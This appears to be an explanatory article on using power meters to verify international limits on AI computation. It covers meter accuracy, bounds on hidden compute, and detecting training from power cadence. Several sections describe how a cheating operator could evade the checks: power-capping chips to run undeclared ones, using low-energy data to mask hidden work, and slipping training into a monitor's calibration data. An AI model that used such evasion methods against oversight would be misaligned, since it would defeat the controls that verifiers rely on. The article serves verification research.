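# Clamp-On Sensors and Inline Revenue-Grade Meters for Monitoring Power in AI Data Centers

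## What a power meter measures in an AI data center and why an agreement would use one

An electricity meter measures the power a circuit delivers. Utilities use meters to bill their customers, and companies that run data centers use them to plan capacity and catch overloaded equipment. Researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI) governance have proposed another use. If governments agreed to limit the amount or kind of AI computation anyone may do, inspectors could install their own meters in data centers and compare the power record with the work the owner says the machines did. The company or state that runs the data center is called the operator, and the party that checks it is called the verifier.

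A verifier can add a meter to an existing building in two ways. It can close a clamp-on sensor around a conductor without cutting or disconnecting anything, or it can have electricians open the circuit and install an inline meter, usually a revenue-grade one, meaning it is accurate enough for billing. The clamp-on sensor is faster and less disruptive to install, but the inline meter is generally more accurate. The value of the extra accuracy depends on where the meter is installed and what the verifier wants to learn from it.

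### From the grid connection to the chip

An AI data center holds thousands of accelerators, chips that quickly do the arithmetic AI models require. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), and NVIDIA's H100 is a common unit of comparison. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to verify AI agreements, puts the power draw of a site with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s at about 10 megawatts (MW) around the clock, or a kilowatt per chip.

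A large site takes its electricity at high voltage because a higher voltage delivers the same power with less current, and the heat lost in a cable grows with the square of the current. A transformer in the on-site substation lowers the voltage for distribution around the grounds, and a smaller transformer beside each hall lowers it again to the level that computer equipment accepts, often 415 volts (V). The smaller transformer supplies a switchboard, a row of cabinets with large circuit breakers. Circuits called feeders run from the switchboard, some to computers and others to pumps and chillers.

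An uninterruptible power supply usually sits between the switchboard and the computers. Its batteries and electronics carry the load until the backup generators start. Power then flows through the busway, a run of enclosed metal bars along a row of racks, with boxes that plug in to draw power. Power supplies in or beside each rack convert the alternating current (AC) to direct current (DC) at around 50 V, and converters next to the chip reduce that to less than 1 V.

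The figures below are typical of a US site that draws 100 MW. Currents are rounded, and AC currents are per conductor.

| Point on the path | Voltage | Load | Current | What a meter there covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | 138,000 V AC | 100 MW | 420 A | The whole site, cooling and losses included |
| Cable to one transformer | 13,800 V AC | 2.5 MW | 106 A | Everything behind that transformer |
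| Feeder from the switchboard | 415 V AC | 2.5 MW | 3,500 A | One section of the facility |
| Busway with eight racks | 415 V AC | 1.04 MW | 1,460 A | One row |
| Rack inlet | 415 V AC | 130 kW | 180 A | One rack, with its fans, network switches and ordinary processors |
| DC bars in the rack | about 50 V DC | 130 kW | 2,600 A | The same rack, after conversion losses |
| One chip | below 1 V DC | 700 W | roughly 900 A | One accelerator; in practice the sensor goes on the cable to its circuit board |

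A meter closer to the chips picks up less cooling and less conversion loss, so the verifier has less to subtract, but covering the whole data center takes more meters. One meter covers a 100 MW grid connection, while the same load split into 2.5 MW feeders needs forty feeders and 120 current sensors, because each feeder has three phase conductors. A site that size has several hundred racks and tens of thousands of chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organization RAND and its partners, describes the same tradeoff. A few standard electricity meters may be enough for a whole data center, while precise readings from single chips could require a redesigned server, with a measuring device between each chip and its power supply.

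Backup equipment complicates metering at any point upstream of it. A meter upstream of the batteries also registers their charging, and when the batteries discharge, it reads low while the chips keep computing. A generator connected downstream of the meter is a worse problem, because the meter never registers its output. Since even an accurate meter misses power that bypasses it, Baker and colleagues would have inspectors look for hidden power cables and unmetered generators, and compare the metered power with the capacity of the cooling plant and the heat leaving the building.

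### Current, voltage and power factor

At any instant, the power in a circuit is its voltage times its current. In an AC circuit both rise, fall and reverse fifty or sixty times a second, so a power meter samples the two waveforms many times per cycle, multiplies each pair of samples and averages the products.

Large loads use three-phase supply, in which three conductors carry alternating currents staggered by a third of a cycle. When the load is the same on all three, the power is

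P = √3 × V × I × PF

where V is the voltage between any two of the conductors, I is the current in each of them, and PF is the power factor: real power divided by the product of voltage and current. The power factor is 1 when the two waveforms coincide, and lower when the current lags the voltage or has a distorted shape.

A feeder carrying 3,500 A at 415 V with a power factor of 0.99 delivers 1.732 × 415 × 3,500 × 0.99 W, or 2.49 MW. At a power factor of 0.95, the same current would deliver 2.39 MW. If the power factor stayed at 0.99 but the voltage fell by 2 percent, it would deliver 2.44 MW. An ammeter would show 3,500 A in all three cases. The 100 kW difference between the first two cases is about what a hundred H100s draw at a kilowatt each.

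A clamp-on sensor measures only current, which it does without the verifier having to open the circuit. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) suggests retrofitting existing sites by clamping a power meter on an input cable, but this is a little harder than it sounds. To measure power, someone must also connect voltage leads to the conductors, or take the voltage from an instrument already there and decide whether to trust it.

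All the current in a house flows through its inline meter, but currents above a few hundred amperes are too large to pass through a billing meter. For these, the installer puts a current transformer (CT) on each conductor. A CT is a magnetic core with a winding that produces a small current proportional to the large one. A CT with a ratio of 4,000 to 5 turns 3,500 A into 4.4 A, and the meter scales the reading back up.

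On a big feeder, the revenue-grade meter and the clamp-on sensor both work from a small copy of the current, and they differ in the core. A closed-core CT has an unbroken ring of magnetic material, so electricians have to disconnect the conductor to pass it through. A split-core CT has a ring that opens, but the small gaps where the halves meet add error. A Rogowski coil, a flexible loop with no iron in it, also opens, and its output follows the rate of change of the current. On a 2.5 MW feeder, the same model of meter could be used with a core that opens or one built into the circuit.

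### What inspectors would ask of the record

Three overview studies set out most of the case for power data. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists energy monitoring as one of ten methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses power as one of several measurements that might reveal what chips are doing. Baker and colleagues cover the mechanics in the most detail. Together, the studies discuss using power records to detect undeclared chips and to determine how much computation ran and what kind it was.

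A hidden cluster of undeclared chips still needs power. Wasil and colleagues describe how a state could look for one from outside, using grid data obtained by its spies or devices that measure activity on the grid. As a precedent, they cite researchers in economics who compared China's reported growth with its energy consumption and suspected that the growth was exaggerated. They note that an operator could evade detection by masking the site's energy use or putting the data center inside a power plant.

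*How to Catch a GPU* says a utility can notice a steady 10 MW load but cannot tell from its size alone that the customer runs AI chips. At 100 kW, enough for about a hundred H100s, a site has no distinguishing power signature from outside. A site that runs on its own generators does not appear in the utility's records, and a hostile state's utility may not cooperate. Scher and Thiergart would rather track the chips through their supply chain than hunt for secret buildings. Power data looks like a supplement to satellite images for finding secret sites.

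Meters are more useful at a site the operator has declared, because the verifier has a list of equipment and can calculate the most power each section should draw. The verifier can also add up the feeder meter readings and compare the total with the reading at the grid connection. If a large difference remains after allowing for losses, something is drawing power from an undeclared branch. This check depends on accurate meters, since a 1 percent error at a 100 MW connection is 1 MW, enough to power about a thousand H100s.

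An agreement might limit the amount of computation in a training run by capping its floating-point operations, the basic additions and multiplications of AI arithmetic, and a power meter could help check that cap. Wasil and colleagues expect that a reasonably accurate total for a site's energy use could be converted into an approximate number of operations, though perhaps only well enough to catch large violations. Baker and colleagues propose a more careful version called compute accounting, which estimates all the computation the chips did and subtracts the amount that the declared work explains. They offer three methods for this, and each requires something different from the meter.

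One method counts chip-hours, which only requires the meter to show which chips were active and for how long. Suppose 10,000 chips run for a thirty-day month, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and the operator declares a training job of 10²⁵ operations. Each chip can do at most 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the verifier assumes that a competent team gets 40 percent of that. The declared job then needs 6.9 million chip-hours, which accounts for 96 percent of the month. This result depends on the 40 percent assumption, since a team that secretly reached 50 percent would have had almost a quarter of the month to spare.

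Another method estimates the work done from the energy used. The verifier multiplies the measured power by the number of operations a chip performs per unit of energy, adds this up over the month, and compares the total with the declared work. Any error in the meter carries directly into the estimate, so this method benefits most from a revenue-grade meter. The conversion from energy to operations is a weak point, because chips redo some calculations during training to save memory, and those repeats use power without adding to the declared count. Baker and colleagues propose that the agreement cap these repeats.

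Their last method checks whether power use over time matches the pattern expected from the declared work. The verifier learns that pattern by running the same job on its own similar chips or by modeling it. This check depends more on how power use changes over time than on how much power the chips draw.

An agreement might forbid large training runs, which build a model, but allow inference, which runs a finished model to answer users. A power meter can help distinguish the two. When thousands of chips train one model together, they compute, pause to exchange results, and compute again, about once a second, and their power use rises and falls with each round. Kimpson and colleagues call this pattern the iteration cadence. They built a detector for it and tested it on data center power traces simulated with a mathematical model. When the operator made no attempt to hide, the detector caught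 at least 96 percent of training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, using only two meter readings a second. They warn that other loads with a similar cycle would also set it off.

A sensor that reads 3 percent high still shows power rising and falling once a second, but a perfectly calibrated meter that responds too slowly may miss it. A clamp-on sensor is therefore nearly as useful as an inline meter for telling training from inference, and the case for an inline meter's accuracy has to rest on counting chips or operations.

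Earlier studies were cautious about using power data to classify work. Scher and Thiergart thought this would be "likely difficult" against a state trying to cheat, though perhaps feasible if the verifier had temporary access to the operator's code. Baker and colleagues call simple classification too coarse to fully meet any of their verification goals. How much a verifier must rely on classification depends on the agreement. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, notes growing interest in schemes that would allow only inference on monitored chips, and cautions against betting mostly on them. The alternative is to allow some training and check that it stays under an agreed number of operations, which Lui calls arguably harder. An inference-only rule mainly requires the verifier to recognize training, but a cap requires it to count operations, so measurement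 accuracy matters again.

### Why the meter should belong to the verifier

Operators already meter their own power, and AI chips report their own consumption, but a cheating operator controls both. Kimpson and colleagues' main argument for external sensors is that on-chip activity logs, taps on the network between chips, and staff interviews all require some trust in the operator's hardware or people, while a meter on the cable does not if the verifier can protect it from tampering.

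Baker and colleagues add that a verifier may not trust the manufacturer of a chip's built-in security features, and that most hardware flaws cannot be repaired after the chip leaves the factory. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A separate sensor, by contrast, can be added to existing equipment and designed for security alone. Baker and colleagues concede that inferring a chip's workload from outside is imprecise and suits agreements that can tolerate a relatively small fraction of undeclared computation.

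The operator mainly worries that an inspector's device could spy on the site or sabotage it. To address this, Baker and colleagues propose that both sides vet a single simple, open design, that the operator take apart a random sample of the devices, and that the devices have no internet connection. Inspectors would read the logs on site under the operator's supervision, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do in nuclear facilities. On these terms, a power sensor seems easier to accept than a network tap because it records no model weights or user messages. Power readings taken at a high rate might still reveal something about how a company trains its models.

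### Agreements and prototypes by December 2026

No international agreement limiting AI computation is in force, so none yet requires these meters. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' Scientific Advisory Board, lists hardware mechanisms as one of four approaches to verification, along with audits, software records and whistleblower protection. The brief does not commit any state to using them.

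The closest thing to a working power-based verifier is a bench experiment. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a Rogowski coil to the supply cable of a single NVIDIA H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current, without measuring voltage. The software learned the current pattern of the declared work (idling and two stages of inference) and flagged anything else. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training, including training that Kimpson disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of 3 seconds.

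Two of Kimpson's other results matter more for anyone planning a deployment. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. That is excellent for one chip, but the same rate across 10,000 separately monitored chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. An operator can also make the monitor miss hidden training by secretly training while the verifier records the declared work. Adding 18 windows of training to the 340 used to set the alarm threshold reduced detection of one hidden run to zero, and nothing in the monitor's output revealed the problem.

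Other prototypes do not rely on power measurements. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes cryptographic proofs that a particular model produced a particular answer, and proposes them as part of a toolkit for checking compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) specifies a secure gateway for data entering and leaving a cluster, but the demonstration device had not been built at the time of writing. Cankaya describes a retrofittable system for rival states in the working draft *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* and asks specialists to find its mistakes. Interest is growing, though. The *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) brought together more than 100 researchers and engineers in May, and its program included analog sensors.

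Panda and McKeon (2026) write in *Trust, but P(verify)* that domestic and international politics obstructed nuclear verification more than technology did, and they expect the same for AI. The state of the instruments still affects how much a treaty would disrupt data centers. David (in Somerville, 2026) says in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools are not yet ready. If governments agreed to a training pause now, they would probably have to close the data centers and check on them with inspectors and satellites. Working verification tools would let the operators switch them back on.

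## How accurate a meter must be to bound the amount of computation

An operator can hide computation by installing undeclared chips or by running extra work on declared ones. Either way, the extra work uses power, so a more accurate meter makes it a little harder to hide. But the verifier also has to estimate how much power the declared work should have used, and that estimate is usually less certain than the meter reading.

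### Undeclared chips

Scher and Thiergart call the search for undeclared chips at a known site "power accounting". The verifier calculates how much power the declared chips should draw, based on their type and number, and compares this with the meter reading. If the reading is higher than expected, the declaration may be incomplete.

One percent of a 100 MW site's power is 1 MW. NVIDIA lists a 100 MW site as holding 40,000 of its current Rubin GPUs, which is 2.5 kW per GPU including cooling and everything else, so 1 MW runs 400 of them. At 40 percent of their peak speed in an 8-bit number format, 400 Rubins would do about 7 × 10²⁴ operations in a thirty-day month. That is about 70 percent of the 10²⁵ operations that the training job in the earlier chip-hour example needed.

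In the worst case, a meter accurate to ±1 percent can let the operator of a 100 MW data center hide 2 MW of power use, enough for 800 Rubin GPUs. An honest operator's meter might read 1 percent high, so the verifier cannot raise an alarm until the reading is 1 percent above the expected figure. That lets a cheating operator use an extra megawatt without triggering the alarm. The cheating operator's meter might also read 1 percent low, which hides another megawatt.

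The expected figure is much harder to estimate than this. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates it for sites with GB200 systems, NVIDIA's generation before Rubin, by multiplying the GPU's rated power by 1.53 for the rest of the server, by 1.14 for network switches and other computing equipment, and by 1.4 for cooling and electrical losses at peak. A GPU rated at 1,200 W then accounts for 2.9 kW at the grid connection. But Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses 1.2 instead of 1.4 for the largest cloud companies, which tend to have more efficient buildings. A 100 MW site holds about 34,100 of these GPUs if the factor is 1.4 and 39,800 if it is 1.2. Inspectors on site could meter the cooling plant separately, which would remove most of this difference.

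They would have more trouble with power limits, because the operator decides how much power each chip may draw. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a cluster of around 83,000 GB200 GPUs whose engineers limited each GPU to 960 W, or 80 percent of its rating. Each GPU runs slower at that limit, but the site can power more of them, and the whole cluster does about 11 percent more work. A cheating operator could use the same setting to power undeclared chips. If the verifier expects 1,200 W per GPU and the operator limits each one to 960 W, every four declared GPUs free enough power to run one undeclared GPU at the same limit.

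NVIDIA now sells this kind of power management as a product and advertises up to 40 percent more GPUs within the same site power. A rack of 72 Rubins needs 227 kW at the highest power setting, so the 556 racks that hold 40,000 Rubins would need 126 MW, more than the site's 100 MW. The chips fit only because they do not all run at that setting. NVIDIA also warns that rated power is a planning figure and "not a prediction of observed workload power."

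Actual power draw also depends on what the chips are doing. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) recorded 72.5 W for an idle H100 and 696 W for one under a stress test. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) fitted a statistical model to servers with eight H100s, and the model predicted their power during training with an average error of 11.5 percent. Estimates based on rated power were off by 27 to 37 percent. Some of this error would cancel across thousands of servers doing different jobs. But if the whole site runs one training job, the errors are probably all in the same direction.

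Epoch AI finds that AI data centers typically average 60 to 80 percent of their power capacity. If a verifier only checked that a 100 MW site's meter reading stayed below full capacity, hidden chips could draw 20 to 40 MW unnoticed, enough for 8,000 to 16,000 Rubins. The verifier could ask the operator to run every declared chip at full power for an hour and record the total, but the operator would switch off the hidden chips for that hour.

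Scher and Thiergart say power accounting is difficult at sites that mix old chips with new ones, or AI chips with ordinary processors. They estimate that chips' performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 each year. A chip two years newer therefore does about two and a half times the work on the same power, and a single power total does not show which chips did the work.

An ordinary 1 percent meter is already far more accurate than the verifier's prediction of the site's power draw. A 0.2 percent meter would add almost nothing to power accounting until the verifier can predict that draw to within a percent or two, which requires knowing what the declared chips were doing.

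### Why one energy total fits many workloads

A verifier who has found every chip may still want to know how many operations the chips did. Baker and colleagues propose estimating this from the energy used, but warn that there is no simple way to infer a chip's rate of computation from outside, since utilization runs from below 1 percent to around 90 percent depending on the job. The surrounding temperature also matters a little. For example, Meta noticed that the throughput of its Llama 3 training run varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day.

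Baker and colleagues still thought the relationship between energy and operations might be predictable with small errors for any given workload. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, asked how large the error could get if the operator was trying to make it large. They start from a simple model of a chip's power:

P = r × F + P₀

P is the chip's power in watts, and F is the number of operations it does each second. r is the energy each operation uses, in picojoules (pJ), or trillionths of a joule. P₀ is the overhead, the power the chip draws without computing. A chip that does a trillion operations a second at 1 pJ each uses 1 W on them.

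r depends on how the chip is used as well as on the chip itself. Arithmetic on 8-bit numbers switches fewer transistors than arithmetic on 32-bit numbers, and multiplying zeros flips fewer bits than multiplying varied data. Fetching numbers from distant memory uses more energy than reusing numbers already on the chip. The energy per operation also rises with the square of the supply voltage, which goes up when the chip runs at a faster clock speed. The operator controls all of these factors, and a power meter cannot separate their effects.

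On the A100, an older NVIDIA chip, an operation on 16-bit numbers used between 1.10 and 2.19 pJ. If 200 W of the chip's power goes to computing, it could be doing between 91 trillion and 182 trillion operations a second. A more accurate meter can't narrow that range, because the chip could draw 200 W at either rate.

### The energy cap and the capacity cap

Kimpson and colleagues assume, in the verifier's favor, that the operator cannot tamper with the meter and that the declared work really ran. The verifier has to confirm by some other method that the work ran. Under these assumptions, their hidden-compute bound, β, is the most undeclared computation that the power record cannot exclude, as a fraction of what the machine could do in the period.

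The verifier knows how many operations the operator declared but not how much energy each one used. To avoid accusing an honest operator, the verifier has to accept any energy total up to the declared number of operations times the highest plausible energy per operation, plus the highest plausible overhead. A cheater does the declared work with as little energy per operation as possible, keeps the overhead as low as possible, and uses the saved energy for hidden work.

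This can be written as a formula. The A100 values apply to a verifier who has a meter and can otherwise confirm only that the declared work used 16-bit numbers.

| Symbol | Meaning | A100 value |
|---|---|---|
| h | Declared operations as a fraction of the most the machine could do in the period | The operator chooses |
| r_high, r_low | Highest and lowest energy per declared operation | 2.19 and 1.10 pJ |
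| r_hidden | Lowest energy per hidden operation | 0.51 pJ |
| ΔP₀ | Gap between the highest and lowest overhead power | 41.2 W |
| F_peak | Peak speed in the declared number format | 312 trillion operations a second |
| γ | Peak speed in the hidden work's number format divided by F_peak | 2 |

The energy cap is the amount of hidden work that the saved energy can pay for, as a fraction of the machine's capacity:

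energy cap = s × h + b

where s = (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden, and b = ΔP₀ / (r_hidden × F_peak).

The term s × h comes from doing the declared work with less energy, so it grows with the amount of declared work. The term b comes from overhead and remains even when the operator declares no work. Both terms are divided by the energy per hidden operation, so the bound is much weaker when hidden work uses little energy per operation.

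Hidden work also needs time on the chip. The declared work occupies at least a fraction h of the period, which leaves 1 − h. An A100's peak speed is twice as high with 8-bit integers as with 16-bit numbers, so hidden 8-bit work can fit twice as many operations into the time left over:

capacity cap = γ × (1 − h)

A machine that spends half its time on declared 16-bit work can therefore run as many hidden 8-bit operations in the other half as it could run 16-bit operations at full load. This is why β can be larger than 1.

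The hidden work has to fit under both caps. The energy cap rises as the operator declares more work, and the capacity cap falls. A cheater does best where they meet, so setting them equal gives the worst case:

h* = (γ − b) / (s + γ)

β* = γ × (s + b) / (s + γ)

A fully busy machine has no time for hidden work, and a nearly idle one has little declared work to mask it. The formula holds as long as b is smaller than γ. If b is larger, the overhead alone could account for the energy used by hidden work throughout the period, and β* is γ.

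### What the A100 measurements gave

To measure how much energy declared work uses per operation, Kimpson and colleagues ran matrix multiplications, whose number of operations can be calculated exactly, on an A100. They tested all 60 combinations of five number formats, two ways of using memory and six kinds of data. Energy use ranged from 0.786 pJ per operation for 8-bit zeros to 19.5 pJ for 32-bit numbers chosen to flip as many bits as possible. The number format changed energy use by a factor of 13.5, the data by 1.88 and memory use by 1.04. Confirming the format therefore narrows the range from a factor of about 25 to a factor of about 2.

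To measure the overhead, they recorded the chip's power draw with no declared work running. It drew 62.9 W when cold and 96.2 W just after a heavy job. They took these readings from the chip's own energy counter. NVIDIA publishes no accuracy figure for the counter on this model, so they assumed the ±5 percent tolerance of older chips, which widened the gap between the two readings from 33.3 W to 41.2 W.

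Hidden work used very little extra energy. In one test, a chip ran a declared job for 30 percent of a ten-second window and hidden multiplications of 8-bit zeros in the idle time. Each hidden operation added about 0.53 pJ, and the analysis used the lower confidence limit of 0.51 pJ. The figure is low partly because the chip would have drawn its idle power anyway, so only the increase above idle counts.

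These values give s = 2.14 and b = 0.26, so β* = 1.16, with the machine 42 percent busy on declared work. A verifier with a meter and a check on the number format therefore cannot rule out that the machine did more hidden operations than it could have done by running in its declared format for the whole period.

A cheater would probably get less than this, since the formula allows the declared work, the overhead and the hidden work to all use their minimum energy at once. Kimpson and colleagues also built an attack, comparing an honest run and a cheating run that did the same declared job. The honest run used data that takes more energy to process, while the cheating run used data that takes less and put the energy saved into hidden 8-bit operations. The cheating run stayed under the alarm threshold and hid 0.41 of a machine's worth of computation. The true worst case on this chip is between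 0.41 and 1.16, and even 0.41 would be a serious gap in an agreement.

Newer chips may be worse because their γ can be larger. NVIDIA rates a Rubin at 4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers and 35 × 10¹⁵ in its 4-bit training format, so γ could be nearly 9 if the operator declared 16-bit work. Using that γ with the other A100 values raises β* from 1.16 to 1.93. Epoch AI believes most frontier training now uses 8-bit floating-point numbers, which would bring γ back to 2. A Rubin's energy use would also differ from an A100's, so 1.93 is only a guide to which way the bound moves.

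### What other checks add

The verifier can reduce β* by learning more about the declared work or by making assumptions about the hidden work. Kimpson and colleagues add these pieces of information and assumptions one at a time, keeping the earlier ones.

Re-executing the declared work lowers β* the most. The verifier runs the same job on the same data on its own chips and measures the energy per operation, so the operator can no longer claim that the job's data made each operation use more energy. That leaves the difference between the verifier's hardware and the operator's, which Kimpson and colleagues assume to be 0.05 pJ per operation, lowering β* to 0.34. When they compared their A100 with three others of the same model, the energy per operation agreed to within 2 or 3 percent, which would give a β* of 0.29 to 0.32. A difference of 0.2 pJ, their figure for chips from different vendors,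 would give about 0.54.

For this step, the verifier has to know the clock speed at which the operator ran the job, which is not yet possible. A faster clock needs a higher voltage, so every operation uses more energy. Kimpson and colleagues could not set the clock on their computing platform, so they estimated the size of this effect from device physics, at a factor of about 1.5. Without a way to observe the clock, β* stays at about 1 and re-execution gains almost nothing. The team suggests that an antenna beside the rack might pick up the clock frequency, but has not tried it.

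A cheater gains nothing useful from hidden multiplications of zeros, so Kimpson and colleagues measured something more realistic, a layer from the open language model Pythia-6.9B running mostly in 8-bit arithmetic on real text. The version that used the least energy took 2.53 pJ per operation, about five times as much as multiplying zeros. If hidden work uses at least that much, β* falls to 0.071. They note that other useful work might use less.

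Finally, a chip that is busy for the whole period cannot draw as little power as a cold one, so the cold readings can be left out. This reduces ΔP₀ from 41.2 W to 31.3 W and β* to 0.059. About 70 percent of what remains comes from the overhead. If a trusted sensor on site measured the overhead directly, β* would fall to an estimated 0.030.

They also consider a verifier who assumes that the hidden work uses 16-bit numbers, on the grounds that nobody could train a frontier model in 8-bit integers. This lowers the figure from 1.16 to 0.66, or from 0.34 to 0.23 with re-execution. The assumption suits the A100, but it looks weaker for newer chips that can train in 8-bit floating-point numbers.

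### Adding the meter's error

All of these figures assume a perfect meter. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that a real meter on the power feed would have a calibration error, which would widen the overhead band, but they do not calculate by how much. The calculation below extends their formula and is not in their paper.

Suppose the meter's reading is off by a constant percentage that the verifier knows only to be within ±g. As with undeclared chips, the verifier has to raise the alarm threshold by g in case an honest operator's meter reads high, and a cheater can hide another g if the meter reads low. At a chip power of 400 W, the rated maximum of the A100, this adds 2g × 400 W to ΔP₀. An honest chip 42 percent busy could draw up to 389 W on the paper's figures, so 400 W is a reasonable choice.

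An error of ±0.2 percent therefore adds 1.6 W, ±1 percent adds 8 W, and ±3 percent adds 24 W. These errors roughly span the range from a good revenue-grade installation to a mediocre clamp-on one. The increase in b is the added power divided by r_hidden × F_peak, which is 159 W for hidden zeros and 789 W for hidden transformer layers.

| What the verifier has | Perfect meter | ±0.2% | ±1% | ±3% |
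|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meter and a check on the number format | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.18 | 1.23 |
| Also re-executes the declared work at a known clock speed | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Also assumes hidden work costs as much as a transformer layer | 0.071 | 0.073 | 0.081 | 0.10 |
| Also excludes cold-chip overhead | 0.059 | 0.061 | 0.069 | 0.089 |

In the top row, the meter's accuracy hardly matters. At the worst-case utilization, the operator could already use 184 W of unexplained power, and a 3 percent meter error adds only 24 W. Even with a perfect meter, the verifier could not rule out a whole machine's worth of hidden work, so buying a more accurate meter would be a waste of money.

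Re-execution cuts the unexplained power to 54 W, so the same 24 W now raises β* by more than 40 percent. In the bottom row, it raises β* by half. If the overhead were reported directly, a 3 percent error would double the bound from 0.030 to 0.060. A more accurate meter is worth paying for only after other checks have removed most of the ambiguity, and the most important of those checks depends on a clock measurement that does not yet exist.

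If the bottom row applied to every chip in the earlier cluster of 10,000, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, a 3 percent meter would allow about 7 × 10²³ more hidden operations over a thirty-day month than a 0.2 percent meter. That is 7 percent of a 10²⁵-operation training job.

The table is slightly pessimistic. The 41.2 W band already includes a tolerance on the overhead readings, so the table counts a little of the error twice. It also assumes that the error favors a cheating operator. The operator cannot choose the direction of the error, but could learn it by comparing its own meters with the verifier's.

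### Noise, bias and repeatability

Kimpson and colleagues assumed a perfect meter because they were thinking of random noise, which makes some readings too high and others too low and averages out over time. If each one-second reading had an independent random error of 1 percent, the total for a month, about 2.6 million readings, would be off by less than 0.001 percent.

A constant bias does not average out. A sensor that reads 1 percent high because of how it was built or installed will still read 1 percent high after a month. The error g in the table is of this kind. Slow drift is nearly as bad, because a sensor that changes with the seasons can be off in the same direction for the whole period an inspector is checking.

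Biases can partly cancel across many meters. If forty equal feeders each have a meter with an independent error of about 1 percent, the error in their total is about 0.16 percent. The errors don't cancel this way if all forty sensors come from the same faulty batch, or if the installer made the same mistake on each one.

Some checks do not need absolute accuracy. If a meter always reads 2 percent high, an extra 1 MW shows up as 1.02 MW, and the verifier will notice it as easily as with a perfect meter. These checks need repeatability, meaning that the meter gives the same reading for the same load next month. The verifier can record the site's draw under inspection and look for changes afterwards. But any hidden load already running during the inspection becomes part of the normal reading, much like the training that Kimpson slipped into the recordings of declared work on the H200. His monitor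 does not need absolute accuracy either, because it uses the pattern of the current and not its size.

Re-execution differs because it compares readings from two meters, one on the verifier's chips and one at the site. The table assumes that the verifier's meter is perfect. If that meter were also off by 3 percent, the measured energy of a declared operation would be wrong by 0.03 to 0.07 pJ, about as much as the whole hardware gap that Kimpson and colleagues allow for. The verifier could avoid most of this error by calibrating both meters against the same reference instrument, because any error in the reference would then affect both readings and largely cancel.

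### From one chip to a whole site

The measurements behind β* come from the internal counters of one chip model in one cluster, not from a meter on the cable. Kimpson and colleagues do not offer a version for a whole facility, where the operator chooses how to spread the declared work over thousands of chips, and they leave open how much that freedom adds. They also use only the total energy. A verifier who studied the full power record over time could probably learn more, because a real chip cannot change its power draw arbitrarily. Recognizing training in that record is a separate problem that depends mostly on the meter's sampling rate.

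An external meter also measures power used by equipment other than the chips. Epoch AI estimates that at GB200 sites, the grid connection carries 2.44 W for every watt that reaches a GPU. If the same ratio held for the A100, a chip drawing 400 W would account for 976 W at the grid, and the meter's percentage error would apply to all of it. A ±3 percent error would then add 59 W per chip instead of 24 W, and the bottom row of the table would rise from 0.089 to 0.13. With a ±1 percent meter at the grid, β* would be 0.083, only slightly better than the 0.089 for a ±3 percent meter on the chips' own supply.

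That comparison assumes the verifier knows exactly how much power the cooling, network and ordinary processors draw. If the verifier could predict their draw only to within ±5 percent, the overhead band would widen by another 58 W per chip, as much as a 3 percent error in the grid meter would add.

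## How fast a meter must sample to recognise training

Whether a meter can show the iteration cadence depends on how often it reports and how long it averages each reading.

### Where the cadence comes from

Power draw rises and falls during training because GPUs work in synchronized rounds. Each GPU processes its own part of a batch of data and calculates how the model's weights should change, and none can start the next round until all have finished and combined their results. The chips run close to their rated power while they compute and can fall close to idle while they exchange results. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025) reports power readings from a large training job on racks of H100 servers, where most of the variation was between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second, or hertz (Hz).

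The rhythm of training iterations is visible in a whole facility's power draw because the chips run in sync. If 10,000 chips each draw 300 W less during the exchange, the total falls by 3 MW. If the same chips rose and fell independently, most of the changes would cancel, and the total would typically vary by about 30 kW. Inference is closer to the independent case because requests arrive at random and the servers keep adding and removing them.

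The size of the power swing varies from job to job. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) models training as a 0.5 to 1.5 Hz cycle in which power drops 30 percent during each exchange. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues, 2026) shows a real trace that swings between 50 and 100 percent of its rated load once a second. On a 2.5 MW feeder, even a 30 percent drop is 750 kW.

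### Following a cadence that drifts

Kimpson and colleagues used Ko and Zhu's model to simulate traces for their training detector, adding a slow drift in the cadence. Real runs drift because an overheating chip or a congested network link holds up every other chip. Each trace lasted five minutes and included a background of smaller training jobs that drew 10 percent of the peak power.

The detector cuts the trace into overlapping 16-second frames. In each frame, it measures the strength of power fluctuations at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, relative to the typical strength in that frame. It then uses a kind of tracking developed for sonar to search for a path from frame to frame that stays on strong frequencies, with a penalty for every jump between frequencies. A training run scores high because its cadence persists and drifts slowly, while the fluctuations of inference don't stay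 at any one frequency for long.

The tracker detected every run whose cadence drifted by up to 0.4 Hz. The 96 percent detection rate is for the largest drift, 1.5 Hz. A simpler test for a peak at one fixed frequency detected 98 percent of perfectly steady runs but only 59 percent once the cadence drifted by 0.1 Hz.

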